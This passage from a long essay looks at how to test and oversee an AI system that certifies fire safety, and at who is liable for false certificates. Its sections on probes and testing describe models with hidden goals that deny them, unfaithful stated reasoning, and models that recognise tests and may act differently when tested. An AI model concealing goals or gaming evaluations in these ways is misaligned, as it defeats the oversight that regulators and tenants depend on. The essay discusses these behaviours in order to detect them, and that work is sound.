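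The researchers tried this method on seven models, using invented cases about job interviews, loans and university places. In one test, adding a sentence that gave a loan applicant a minority religion made Claude Sonnet 4 approve 3.7 percentage points more applications. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed. In one pair of responses, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one version of the applicant, but said good credit outweighed the same ratio for the other. A reader who saw only one of these responses would have had no reason to doubt it.

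The effects on hiring were mostly between 3 and 5 points. A third of all the effects reported have 95% intervals that include zero, so some may not be real. Small effects still matter for a body that issues 10,000 certificates a year, because 4% of them is 400 buildings. A sample of 200 could easily miss an effect of that size. The examiner would need about 550 buildings for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approvals from 96% to 92%, if she treated the samples as independent.

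Testing many facts also produces false alarms. If she tested 40 irrelevant facts and accepted any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, she would expect about two to look important. Arcuschin and colleagues divide the 5% by the number of facts tested, which would make the limit 0.125% here. The invented result for the company's name has a probability well below that limit.

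The examiner should change the company's name everywhere in the file before concluding that the system favours certain companies. If she changed it in the inspector's report but left the old name in the maintenance log, the system may have refused buildings because the documents disagreed. She should also try several replacement names, some well known and some not. If approvals fall only for the unknown companies, the system is probably using the name as a sign of good maintenance, much as it used the letterhead.

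### Removing steps from the reasoning

An examiner can test the chain of thought more directly by deleting one sentence and having the model finish from what is left. In the fire case, the examiner could delete "the stairwell door appears closed" and see whether the system still approves.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested the stated reasoning of 16 models in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. They call a step necessary if removing it changes the answer, and sufficient if it alone produces the same answer. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, removing a step changed o4-mini's answer 88% of the time, but GPT-5.4's only 0.1% of the time. They describe reasoning like GPT-5.4's as decoration.

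That conclusion is too strong, because the reasoning may contain several steps that are each enough to give the answer. In one example the review included the words "very, very slow", and each of GPT-5.4's five steps was enough to identify the review as negative. Basu and Chakraborty reply that a rate of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer, because with k routes, removing a step would change the answer at most 1/k of the time. But that formula implies at most 1,000 routes, which is compatible with two. If there are two complete routes, removing one step never changes the answer. The model can also still see the review, so it may not need any written reasoning for such an easy question.

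Another of their results shows the same problem. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of a set of mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately and 96% when it could reason first, so the reasoning clearly helped. Yet removing a single step changed its answer only about 1% of the time. If deleting one sentence about a door has no effect, an examiner should therefore delete everything about the doors before drawing a conclusion.

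The method seems most useful where the evidence conflicts. For three models, removing a step seldom changed the answer on ordinary reviews, but it changed 28% to 35% of answers when a review mixed praise and criticism. A building with a tidy maintenance log but a photograph of a wedged door would therefore be a good test case. Telling a model to justify every step hardly helped. One model wrote more steps, but the share that were necessary rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

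### Questioning separate sessions

*PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) uses methods from interrogation to test AI systems that play the part of an ordinary person. The program asks follow-up questions based on earlier answers, checks claims about the outside world on the web, and repeats its opening questions at the end. In one example, a character describes himself as a full-time professor and later as part-time. None of the eight groups of AI characters was as consistent overall as a group of 63 real people.

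The techniques transfer quite well to the fire system, even though it has a file to refer to and those characters had to invent many details of a life. The examiner can ask which photograph showed the door, then what in that photograph showed that the door was closed, and compare the answer with the picture. Kim and colleagues repeated their questions within one conversation, where a model can copy its earlier answers, but repeating them in separate sessions prevents this.

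Each session should receive the original file and the verdict, but no earlier explanation. Suppose the examiner opens ten sessions and asks each for the main reason for an approval. If four cite the sprinklers, three the alarm and three the width of the stairs, she can't treat any one answer as a reliable account of how the system reached its verdict. If all ten cite the sprinklers, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten human witnesses, because the sessions use the same weights and read the same file, so they may all make the same plausible mistake.

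She can learn more from the comparison by telling some of the sessions that the system refused the building, as in the experiment where people defended a choice of photograph they had not made. If those sessions explain the refusal as fluently as the others explain the approval, and none objects, the explanations are probably based on the verdict each session was given. She would then have to rely on reruns.

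### Measurements inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity and estimates, for example, whether it is making a statement it represents as false. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 examples of true and false statements. They then added a follow-up question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", supplied the answer "Yes" and then "No", and compared the probe's readings for the two answers.

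In the test closest to questioning a certifier, researchers chose questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then used a hint to change its answer. They then asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. For Qwen models with at least nine billion parameters, the probe separated true from false replies almost perfectly. So did a much simpler comparison of the model's probabilities of replying with an admission or a denial. Some providers report these probabilities to customers, so a body might be able to use them without access to the weights.

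The probes had more mixed results on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. On the scale where 0.5 is guessing, they scored between 0.90 and 0.997 for five models, just over 0.8 for two, and 0.63 for the last. Comparing the probabilities of admission and denial worked about as well as the probes on average.

One of these models promoted a fictional cloud company, but only when its instructions described the user as a business customer. A probe detected 94% of its false denials under those instructions and 2% when the instructions described a free user. The hidden goal may not have been active for free users. This is another reason to question the fire system only under its original instructions.

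Even a good probe would produce many false alarms. Suppose it detects 94% of false answers and wrongly flags 2% of true ones, and that 50 of the year's 10,000 certificates come with a false answer (the 50 is an invented figure). It would flag 47 of those 50 and about 199 certificates with true answers, so roughly four out of five alarms would be mistaken. That error rate is acceptable if an alarm leads to a rerun, but not if it leads to an accusation.

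A probe for falsehood is also unlikely to help if nothing in the model's internal activity contradicts its answer, which might be the case when the system leaves out the company's name. Karvonen and colleagues looked for causes instead. They gave an AI investigator three tools that describe a model's internal activity, but none improved the investigator's predictions of whether an edit would change the model's behaviour. The tools usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever described one as causing the other. For now, changing the file seems a better way to find a cause than inspecting the model.

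### How the tests can mislead

Language models tend to agree with the person asking. If the examiner says, "You approved this because of the sprinklers, didn't you?", she learns very little if the model agrees. She should suggest the opposite in another session. If the model agrees in one session that the sprinklers decided the approval and in the other that they were irrelevant, her questions produced the answers. Basu and Chakraborty suspect that models whose reasoning steps matter more are also more prone to agreeing with the questioner, but the correlation across 11 models was weak enough to be due to chance.

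Edits can also create unlikely combinations of details, such as a fire file with a three-year-old sprinkler test for a building finished last year. Arcuschin and colleagues found that their software sometimes did this, and they used a language model to filter out edits that changed more than the intended fact. Karvonen and colleagues also removed such edits from their evaluation. One check is to give an inspector a mixture of original and edited files and ask her which look wrong. If she can pick out the edited files, the system may be reacting to their oddness.

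The hardest problem is a system that behaves differently when somebody tests it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no amount of testing from outside can prove that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during the test leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They cite experiments in which models distinguished tests from real use.

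The body can make the system less likely to recognise a test by sending edited files through its normal software, mixed with the day's real cases, and blocking the resulting certificates. But Seth and Sankarapu's logical point still holds, because a system might recognise even a well-disguised test. They would add evidence from inside the model, but admit that the methods are not yet mature enough to settle the question. They also accept that outside tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as whether a model is biased in a specified way. Such tests may therefore be enough to check whether a company's name affects approvals, but not whether the system has any hidden preference at all.

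### What a pass establishes

The system passes if it predicts its own decisions well, its approvals change when the examiner alters the facts it cited, and none of the other facts she tries make a difference. The body then has good evidence that, in files like these, the stated reasons influenced the system's decisions as it claimed. Repeated reruns of the file for the building that burned can show whether the sprinkler test mattered in that case.

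If changing the company's name altered none of 200 decisions, it could still alter up to about 1.5% of decisions overall, using the usual 95% confidence limit. That would be about 150 certificates in a year of 10,000. The result is also weak evidence about types of building that were not in the sample and about later versions of the model.

Passing these tests also does not show that the building was safe. The system may correctly report that it relied on a maintenance log that a contractor had forged. It can also pass every test while depending on a fact that nobody thought to change, such as the letterhead. The tester's report should therefore list every fact she changed, so that whoever signs the certificates can see what she left out.

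## When a human signature adds accountability

Institutions that automate a judgment usually respond to doubts about it by having a person sign the result. The certification body could send its system's approvals to a fire engineer, along with the tester's report, and print her name on every certificate. Tenants would then have someone to call, but they couldn't tell from her name whether she had judged their building herself.

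An engineer's signature could mean that she examined the file and thinks the building meets the standard, or only that the certifying body adopts whatever the AI system decided. A body can honestly offer either, but most tenants will assume that a named engineer has looked at the evidence.

### What a signatory needs

The engineer needs the photographs and maintenance logs themselves, because she cannot object to the wedged door if a summary leaves it out. She also needs enough time to examine them. If she signs 10,000 certificates over 250 eight-hour working days, she must sign 40 a day, which gives her 12 minutes for each. Looking at 200 photographs for five seconds each takes nearly 17 minutes, so she could not get through them all. At half an hour per building, the work would take 5,000 hours a year and require about three people.

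A competent engineer knows how the system tends to fail as well as knowing about fire doors. If the tester has found that the system is more likely to approve files that name a well-known managing company, the engineer should check those files most carefully. She must also be free to refuse. If an approval takes one click but a refusal takes a form and a conversation with her manager, she will probably refuse less often than she should.

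Finally, she needs to write her own reasons from the evidence. If she copies the system's reasons, she can only relay its judgment when the regulator questions her, much as the substitute analyst in *Smith v. Arizona* relayed an absent analyst's findings. If she has formed her own view of the doors, the regulator can test that view, and it matters less whether the system's stated reasons were faithful. Her account may still be wrong, as the shoppers' accounts of their stockings were, but the regulator will at least be questioning the person who made the judgment.

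### The AI Arbitrator, from upload to award

The American Arbitration Association and its international division (together the AAA-ICDR) have built a signature into their AI Arbitrator. The tool has been available since November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) gives the limit on claims as $25,000 and describes the procedure.

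Suppose a roofer claims $18,000 from a builder. Both must agree to use the system, or the case goes to ordinary arbitration. The roofer uploads his exhibits and legal authorities, and the system writes descriptions of them that he can edit. The builder files a response, and further replies may follow. The system then prepares a checklist of possible conflicts of interest, which the parties confirm. The association assigns a human arbitrator, and either party can object to that person.

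Next the system summarises the case, and both parties check the summary and comment on it. The arbitrator reviews the summary and comments, and confirms the structure the system will follow in its legal analysis. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the system then drafts an award with citations to the record. The arbitrator reviews the reasoning and the outcome, makes any changes and issues the final award.

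Having the parties check the summary is a good safeguard. The roofer has a strong incentive to notice that the system has ignored his best photograph, and he can complain before it affects the result. Nobody makes this check for the tenants, because the owner who supplies the fire file wants an approval. The arbitrator also intervenes before there is a draft to agree with. But she first sees the outcome as a finished award with reasons, and the published steps don't require her to write down her own view beforehand.

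The association claims cost savings of 35% to 45% and time savings of 20% to 25% on its page *AI Arbitrator*. According to an article on Mondaq, the association projects that a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a larger time saving of roughly 40% to 50%. All these figures come from the association, and they don't show how long the arbitrator spends with the exhibits, which a losing party would want to know. For a claim this small, an arbitrator who read everything from scratch could cost a large part of the amount in dispute.

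The article quotes Andrew Barton, the vice president in charge of the system, as saying that a human arbitrator "remains responsible for the decision and the signed award". According to another Mondaq article, the association's general standards on AI go further by instructing arbitrators to review the evidence directly and verify AI output against trusted materials. The same article suggests that an arbitrator is at less risk if she reaches her findings first and uses AI only to draft or organise them than if she has AI review the record and generate a ruling, and adds little analysis.

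The AI Arbitrator works in the riskier order, so much depends on the analysis the human arbitrator adds. The parties' consent answers part of the objection, since they chose a procedure in which a machine writes the draft. But they also agreed that a person would decide, and they would not get that if the arbitrator approved drafts without reading the exhibits.

### Delegated judgment in court

An American federal court had a chance to consider delegation to AI in a dispute over computer games. John LaPaglia had accused Valve, which owns the online shop Steam, of raising prices by breaking competition law. An arbitrator rejected his claims in January 2025, and LaPaglia asked the court to set the award aside, alleging among other things that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI.

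The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) quotes LaPaglia's evidence. The award mentioned horror elements on the children's gaming platform Roblox, which he said nobody had raised in the arbitration. His lawyer's clerk also showed the paragraph to ChatGPT, which replied that its awkward phrasing suggested an AI had written it. Valve answered that this reply was LaPaglia's only purported evidence, and that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned his lawyer for submitting AI-invented citations.

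ChatGPT's reply is very weak evidence, because a language model has no special way of recognising who wrote a paragraph. The unsupported facts are better evidence, but the arbitrator could also have introduced them by searching the web himself. A record of his drafts and any prompts would have come much closer to settling the matter.

In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition in December because it lacked jurisdiction. The petition raised no question of federal law and did not show that more than $75,000 was at stake. The court did not decide whether arbitrators may use AI, so the order is no authority on that question. Valve told the court that a state court in Washington had already confirmed the award.

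A Canadian court did decide the question four months later. In August 2025, an arbitrator had dismissed a Montreal care home's claim for about $1.2 million from the public health authority because the home missed a 90-day deadline for giving notice of the dispute. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court set his award aside. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the decision as apparently the first by a state court to set aside an award drafted by AI.

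The arbitrator had cited one article and four earlier decisions to support his reasoning. Nobody could find the article, and none of the four decisions existed. The reference numbers he gave for the three court decisions led to unrelated cases. The health authority argued that the court needed expert evidence to conclude that he had used AI, but the judge was satisfied on the balance of probabilities that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to check the result.

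Under Quebec law, a court can set an award aside if the arbitrator did not follow the procedure the parties had agreed to, but not because the award is wrong or even unreasonable. The judge asked whether there had been a significant breach of that procedure, then weighed the nature of the breach, whether it undermined the integrity of the arbitration and how far it had affected the award. A minor irregularity that could not have influenced the outcome would not be enough.

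The parties had chosen this arbitrator, so they were entitled to his decision. The judge said arbitrators may use research assistants and clerks as long as they remain responsible for writing the reasons. His practical reason, borrowed from Quebec's Court of Appeal, was that people often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it in writing. The only authorities behind the arbitrator's reasoning were invented, so a more careful look might have changed his mind. The judge ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator, but added that an award with some false references, or one drafted with AI help, would not always deserve the same treatment.

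The ruling protects the parties' right to a person's judgment even when the result may have been correct. The court rejected a separate argument that the award was contrary to public policy, because Quebec's courts had upheld similar notice requirements before. A new arbitrator might therefore dismiss the claim again, but would need genuine reasons for doing so.

The ruling relies heavily on luck to detect delegation, though. An arbitrator who let a better system decide everything would leave no such trace if the award cited real cases. An arbitrator could also decide the case personally and then misuse AI for the citations. For fire certificates, a forum would need the kind of record that nobody had in either case, including what the signatory opened and when, and what she wrote before she saw the system's verdict.

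### The allegations against Delve

Compliance reports raise the same problem on a larger scale. Many companies that buy software ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, in which a licensed accounting firm gives an independent opinion on the seller's security controls. The start-up Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for these audits.

In March 2026 an anonymous client accused Delve of faking audit reports. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the company wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, before any independent review, and that the accounting firms merely approved them. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve gave clients minutes of board meetings that never took place. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, reports the claim that 493 of 494 reports in a leaked set were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors.

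Delve denies this. According to Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026), the company describes itself as an automation platform that gives information to auditors, and says that only independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports and opinions. It says it gives clients templates for documenting their processes, not pre-filled evidence. In May 2026, Chio, whose own company sells tools for assessing suppliers, still described the allegations as unproven.

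Both the allegations and the denial depend on what the auditors did before signing. If they examined each client's controls, it would matter much less that Delve had prepared the paperwork. Similar wording proves little by itself, because audit reports contain a lot of standard text. Identical descriptions of test results at hundreds of different companies would be much harder to explain, and the auditors' working papers should show whether they did any tests. DeepDelver also claims that the product contained practically no AI, so the case may turn out to be about templates, which an auditor can sign without reading just as easily as a model's output.

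DeepDelver admits that the client's staff lacked the time to rewrite policies they knew were inaccurate, so they adopted them anyway. If that is true, the client's staff, like the auditors, put their names to statements they had not made true.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the professional standards for SOC 2 reports, including the requirement that auditors be independent of what they examine. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, an American accountant asks whether the institute monitors firms that sign large numbers of uniform reports, and urges it to police the use of its logo. State boards govern individual accountants, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) becomes involved when public companies are affected, so it is less clear who protects a private customer.

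The accountant compares the allegations with a case in which a regulator did make findings. In 2024 the SEC charged the audit firm BF Borgers over work used in more than 1,500 filings. Every one of the audits was signed, but according to the SEC's order, staff had copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never happened. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

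### When the score is already the decision

Courts applying European data protection law have had to determine who makes a decision when a person formally takes it but follows a machine. In *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21, decided in December 2023), a lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision.

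The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice was also worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from the agency, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

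The Court's reasoning applies well to fire certificates. The test is what usually happens after the machine produces its result, regardless of the signatory's job title. If the engineer approves whatever the system approves, the system is the certifier and she only signs the certificate.

The phrase "draws strongly" is problematic because people rightly draw strongly on good evidence. A doctor nearly always follows a reliable blood test, but we don't say that the laboratory prescribed the treatment. The treatment is still her decision because she knows what the test measures and can recognise a result that doesn't fit the patient. A signatory who nearly always agrees with the system may be exercising judgment in the same way, so the body has to check whether the signatory would notice a mistake.

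### How often reviewers catch mistakes

Researchers have tested this by planting errors in the advice professionals receive. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggested category was wrong for 12 of the 40 images. The least experienced readers chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82% to 46%, but they still misclassified most of the images that came with wrong suggestions.

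*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports that explanations did not stop biased AI advice from making clinicians less accurate. The 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of patients' breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. Their accuracy without AI was 73%. Advice from a deliberately biased model, which for example favoured pneumonia whenever a patient was over 80, reduced it by 11.3 percentage points. When the advice came with images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the original level, and the difference between the two results may be due to chance. A fire engineer may similarly gain little protection from reading the system's stated reasons.

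Training in the use of AI may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors with this training advice from ChatGPT on six cases. Doctors who received sound advice throughout scored 84.9% on average, while those who received advice with planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%. Because the other three cases contained no errors, the difference between the averages probably understates the harm in the cases that did.

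In all three experiments, errors were common. In certification they may be rare, which makes them harder to spot. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for a tool in images cluttered with other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If one approval in a hundred is wrong, the engineer will usually review dozens of valid files between errors.

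These percentages don't apply directly to the fire engineer, who works with a whole file and may spend longer on it than a volunteer in an experiment. But together they are good evidence that the body can't assume she will catch most errors just because she is qualified and has been told to look.

One remedy is to delay showing the system's verdict. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people followed wrong AI advice less often when they had to decide for themselves first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they saw the advice and an explanation immediately. The designs that worked best were also the least popular. If it is impractical for the engineer to judge every building before seeing the system's verdict, she could do so for a random tenth of the files, or 1,000 a year. This would also show how often she and the system disagree when they judge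 independently.

### Signs of an empty signature

The easiest number for institutions to report is the override rate, the share of the system's decisions that the signatory changes. A very low rate looks suspicious, but a good system needs few corrections. In the invented example below, three signatories each review 1,000 approvals and refuse 10, so each has an override rate of 1%. The body then gives each of them 50 more files that the system appears to have approved, all for buildings that an inspector has found to be unsafe.

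| Signatory | Wrong approvals among the 1,000 | Wrong approvals she refused | Sound approvals she refused | Planted errors caught out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 9 | 1 | 45 |
| Beth | 80 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Clara | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Anna is doing her job, and her override rate is low because her system rarely makes mistakes. Beth's system is much worse, and she misses 71 of its 80 mistakes. Clara may be refusing the occasional file at random to make her record look respectable. The body would normally see only that their override rates are identical, because it does not know which of the 1,000 approvals were wrong. Planted errors reveal the difference, and fifty are enough to tell Anna from Beth, but not to tell a signatory who catches 90% of errors from one who catches 80%.

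Airports already do something like this by inserting fictitious weapons into the X-ray images that screeners check. The certification body can mix files containing planted errors with real cases, as it does for reruns. The errors should include those the system actually makes, because a signatory who catches every missing alarm test may still miss a wedged door in a file from a reputable company. Frequent planting may also keep signatories more alert, in which case the results will overstate how well signatories perform without it.

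Review time is mainly useful for identifying inadequate reviews. If an engineer approves a file with 200 photographs in 40 seconds, she has not looked at it properly. Twelve minutes is weaker evidence that she has, because she may have left the file open while doing something else. Comparing the time she spends on simple files with the time she spends on files with conflicting evidence is more informative. The body can also check whether she ever asks for another photograph or sends out an inspector, and whether her written reasons differ from one building to the next.

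Outsiders cannot see most of this. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests that a company relying on a SOC 2 report should ask who performed the audit, whether they had a conflict of interest and whether the findings make sense. A tenant could reasonably ask the certification body how often its signatories catch errors planted to test them. She would learn much more from that than from an engineer's name and qualifications.

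If Beth's results are typical, the body could give its engineers more time, or send inspectors to buildings where the evidence is doubtful. Or it could take the engineers' names off the certificates and sign in its own name, stating that a system made the assessment and how often that system is wrong. This would not add a second judgment on the building, but the body would still have to answer for the certificate and perhaps pay if it was false. It would also be fairer to Beth, who would otherwise be blamed for judgments she had no realistic chance to make.

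## Who is liable for a false certificate under present law

A resident injured in the fire might sue the certification body, any outside firm that ran the AI system for it, the developer or the building's owner, regardless of who signed the certificate. Courts have said little so far about certificates from AI systems, so the best guide is how they treat human certifiers, who pay damages less often than the people relying on them might expect.

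### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants, which it could sell in the EU only if a notified body had assessed its quality system. PIP hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV approved the system in October 1997 and renewed its approval three times, according to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court. In March 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also approved the design of the implants, for which PIP had specified a gel made by Nusil. Auditors from TÜV and its French subsidiary visited PIP repeatedly to check that it was following the approved system.

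In October 2002 PIP began filling implants with unapproved industrial silicone. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil vom 27. Februar 2020* (2020) explains that TÜV always announced its visits, so PIP could switch back to the approved gel and hide the evidence beforehand. French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010, and the authorities advised women to have the implants removed. PIP went into liquidation that month. According to Neumann's *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“*, PIP's insurance covered only harm in French territory, and the Court of Justice of the European Union did not regard this limit as indirect discrimination on grounds of nationality. Thousands of women therefore sued the certifier.

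One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV and argued that a look at PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law had required TÜV to do. The EU court's answer, summarised in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), was that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the implants or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court added that notified bodies are there to protect patients, and left it to national law to decide when a careless one must compensate them.

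The Bundesgerichtshof dismissed Schmitt's appeal in June 2017 because it was bound by the lower court's finding that TÜV had not breached any duty. In February 2020 it ruled on a health insurer's claim for €50,287 for operations on 26 women, in which the lower court had not decided whether TÜV had breached a duty. The Bundesgerichtshof rejected the argument that TÜV's contract with PIP also protected the patients, because PIP had wanted only access to the market. But it held that the women could have a claim in tort, the law of civil wrongs, because the rules on notified bodies exist to protect individual patients. It sent the case back to the appeal court in Nuremberg to consider whether TÜV had breached those rules.

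One of the court's reasons applies to any certifier paid by its clients. If TÜV is too strict, the manufacturer can sue it for breach of contract. If patients could not sue it for being too lax, the risk of liability would push it only towards approval. The court also noted that people can claim compensation from a state authority that carelessly approves a medicine, so it would be odd to exempt a private body that does similar work.

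French courts disagreed for a decade. In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, as National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports. The court awarded 1,700 claimants a provisional €3,400 each. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this in 2015, but in 2017 the Toulon court awarded €3,000 each to another 20,000 claimants, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The Cour de cassation quashed the 2015 ruling in 2018. In February 2021 the Aix-en-Provence court announced that it was the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021). Three months later the Paris appeal court also held TÜV liable, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010. TÜV's lawyer objected that this contradicted a January ruling by the Versailles appeal court, Le Quotidien du Médecin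 reports.

The Cour de cassation settled the main question in May 2023, and its reasoning depended on PIP's purchasing records. PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, although it made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. It had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from the database but never falsified the entries for Nusil. TÜV's auditors had inspected the purchasing department, and they told criminal investigators that verifying supplies was one of the first steps of an audit. The court agreed that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly that called for an unannounced visit, and that such a visit would have exposed the fraud. Asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered would also have exposed it.

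The court upheld the findings against TÜV and against its French subsidiary, which had worked on the audits as a subcontractor. But it quashed the appeal court's order on damages, which had made them pay for implants going back to April 2001, even though the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the anomaly in November 2004. The court sent that part of the case to the appeal court in Lyon. In January 2026 the Toulon court made final awards of €6,000 to €47,000 to 371 women, most of them British, EFE reports. Their lawyer expects a series of similar decisions over the next two years.

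The French and German courts differed less on the law than these results suggest. Both applied the European rule, and by 2020 both accepted that a careless notified body could owe patients compensation. The French claimants had purchasing records and auditor interviews from a criminal investigation, whereas the court in Schmitt's case had no finding of any breach.

An AI system could weaken a certifier's legal position. TÜV's auditors were at fault because they checked the purchasing department and missed what its records showed. An AI system that certifies fire safety reads every page of every file, so the certification body could hardly argue that it never had the photograph of the wedged door. If the body's tests have also shown that approvals depend on the managing company's name, it has evidence of a fault in its own process, and a court would probably expect it to act. Fear of finding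 such evidence is a bad reason to avoid testing, though it might lead a cautious lawyer to advise against it. The French ruling weakens that advice because it held TÜV responsible for an anomaly its auditors should have recognised, whether or not they did.

Liability also depends heavily on the duties that legislators impose. After the scandal, the EU required notified bodies for medical devices to carry out unannounced audits. In July 2026 the TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warned that a proposed reform would largely abolish them. The association has an interest in keeping these audits because its members sell them, but without the duty to carry them out, patients would find it harder to prove that a certifier had breached a duty.

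### Why auditors rarely have to pay strangers

The implants injured people physically. When a false certificate only costs people money, courts are much more reluctant to make the certifier pay anyone except its client.

The classic American case is *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche* (1931). The accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified a rubber importer's balance sheet and supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that the company would show them to lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of over $1 million, but the company was insolvent and had invented some of the customer debts it listed as assets. Ultramares lent the company money and lost much of it. New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim. Judge Cardozo feared that accountants would face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he allowed a claim for fraud, which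 a jury might infer if the accountants had certified the figures without any genuine belief in them.

In *Caparo Industries v. Dickman* (1990), Caparo bought shares in another company, Fidelity, and then took it over. Fidelity's audited accounts reported a profit of £1.3 million, but Caparo alleged that Fidelity had actually lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care, even though Caparo already owned some shares when it bought the rest. The law required an audit so that shareholders as a group could supervise the directors, not so that individual investors could decide what to buy. The auditors did not owe a duty merely because they could have foreseen the purchase.

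Many American states follow a somewhat more generous rule, set out in section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Anyone who carelessly supplies false information in the course of business must compensate a limited group of people for financial losses they suffer by justifiably relying on it. The group consists of people the supplier intended the information for or knew the client would pass it on to. They must have relied on it in the kind of transaction the supplier had in mind, or a similar one. If the supplier has a public duty to give the information, the group includes everyone that duty is meant to protect.

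Suppose a buyer overpays by €40,000 for a flat because of the false fire certificate. Under *Ultramares* she would probably lose, because she had no dealings with the certification body. Under *Caparo* the court would ask what the certificate was for, and might decide that its purpose was to keep people safe, not to support the price of flats. Under section 552 she has a better chance if the body knew that the owner wanted the certificate to sell the flat. German law might also help her. The patients' contract argument failed partly because TÜV's work was invisible to them, but the Bundesgerichtshof accepts that an expert may owe a duty to third parties whose trust the report was meant to win.

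Cardozo's fear has some basis. In the implant litigation, the victims' lawyer multiplied 400,000 patients worldwide by €15,000 each and arrived at €6 billion, Le Quotidien du Médecin reports. With automation, a single flaw can produce similar totals. If the 400 buildings approved because of a familiar letterhead had 30 flats each, and every buyer overpaid by €20,000, the losses would be €240 million. At a fee of €500, the body would earn €5 million a year from all 10,000 certificates (these figures are invented too). But this liability would not be indeterminate in Cardozo's sense. The body knows which buildings it has certified and how many flats they contain, whereas an auditor cannot know how many people might read a company's accounts. The losses are large because one error affected so many buildings, and that seems a poor reason to let the body ignore them.

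Courts are more willing to protect people from physical harm. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a Californian court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. But in *Marc Rich v. Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), the House of Lords rejected a claim for cargo lost when a ship sank after a surveyor had let it sail with temporary repairs. Nobody was claiming for an injury, and established rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners. The injured resident therefore starts in a much stronger position than the buyer.

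### When nobody at the certification body judged the building

Even so, the resident has to prove somebody's fault in most claims. National laws vary, but her options would usually look like this.

| Defendant | Usual legal basis | What she must prove | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification body | Negligence, or breach of a law meant to protect residents | The body was careless, and a refusal would have led to repairs | It tested and supervised the system properly, or a forged document deceived it |
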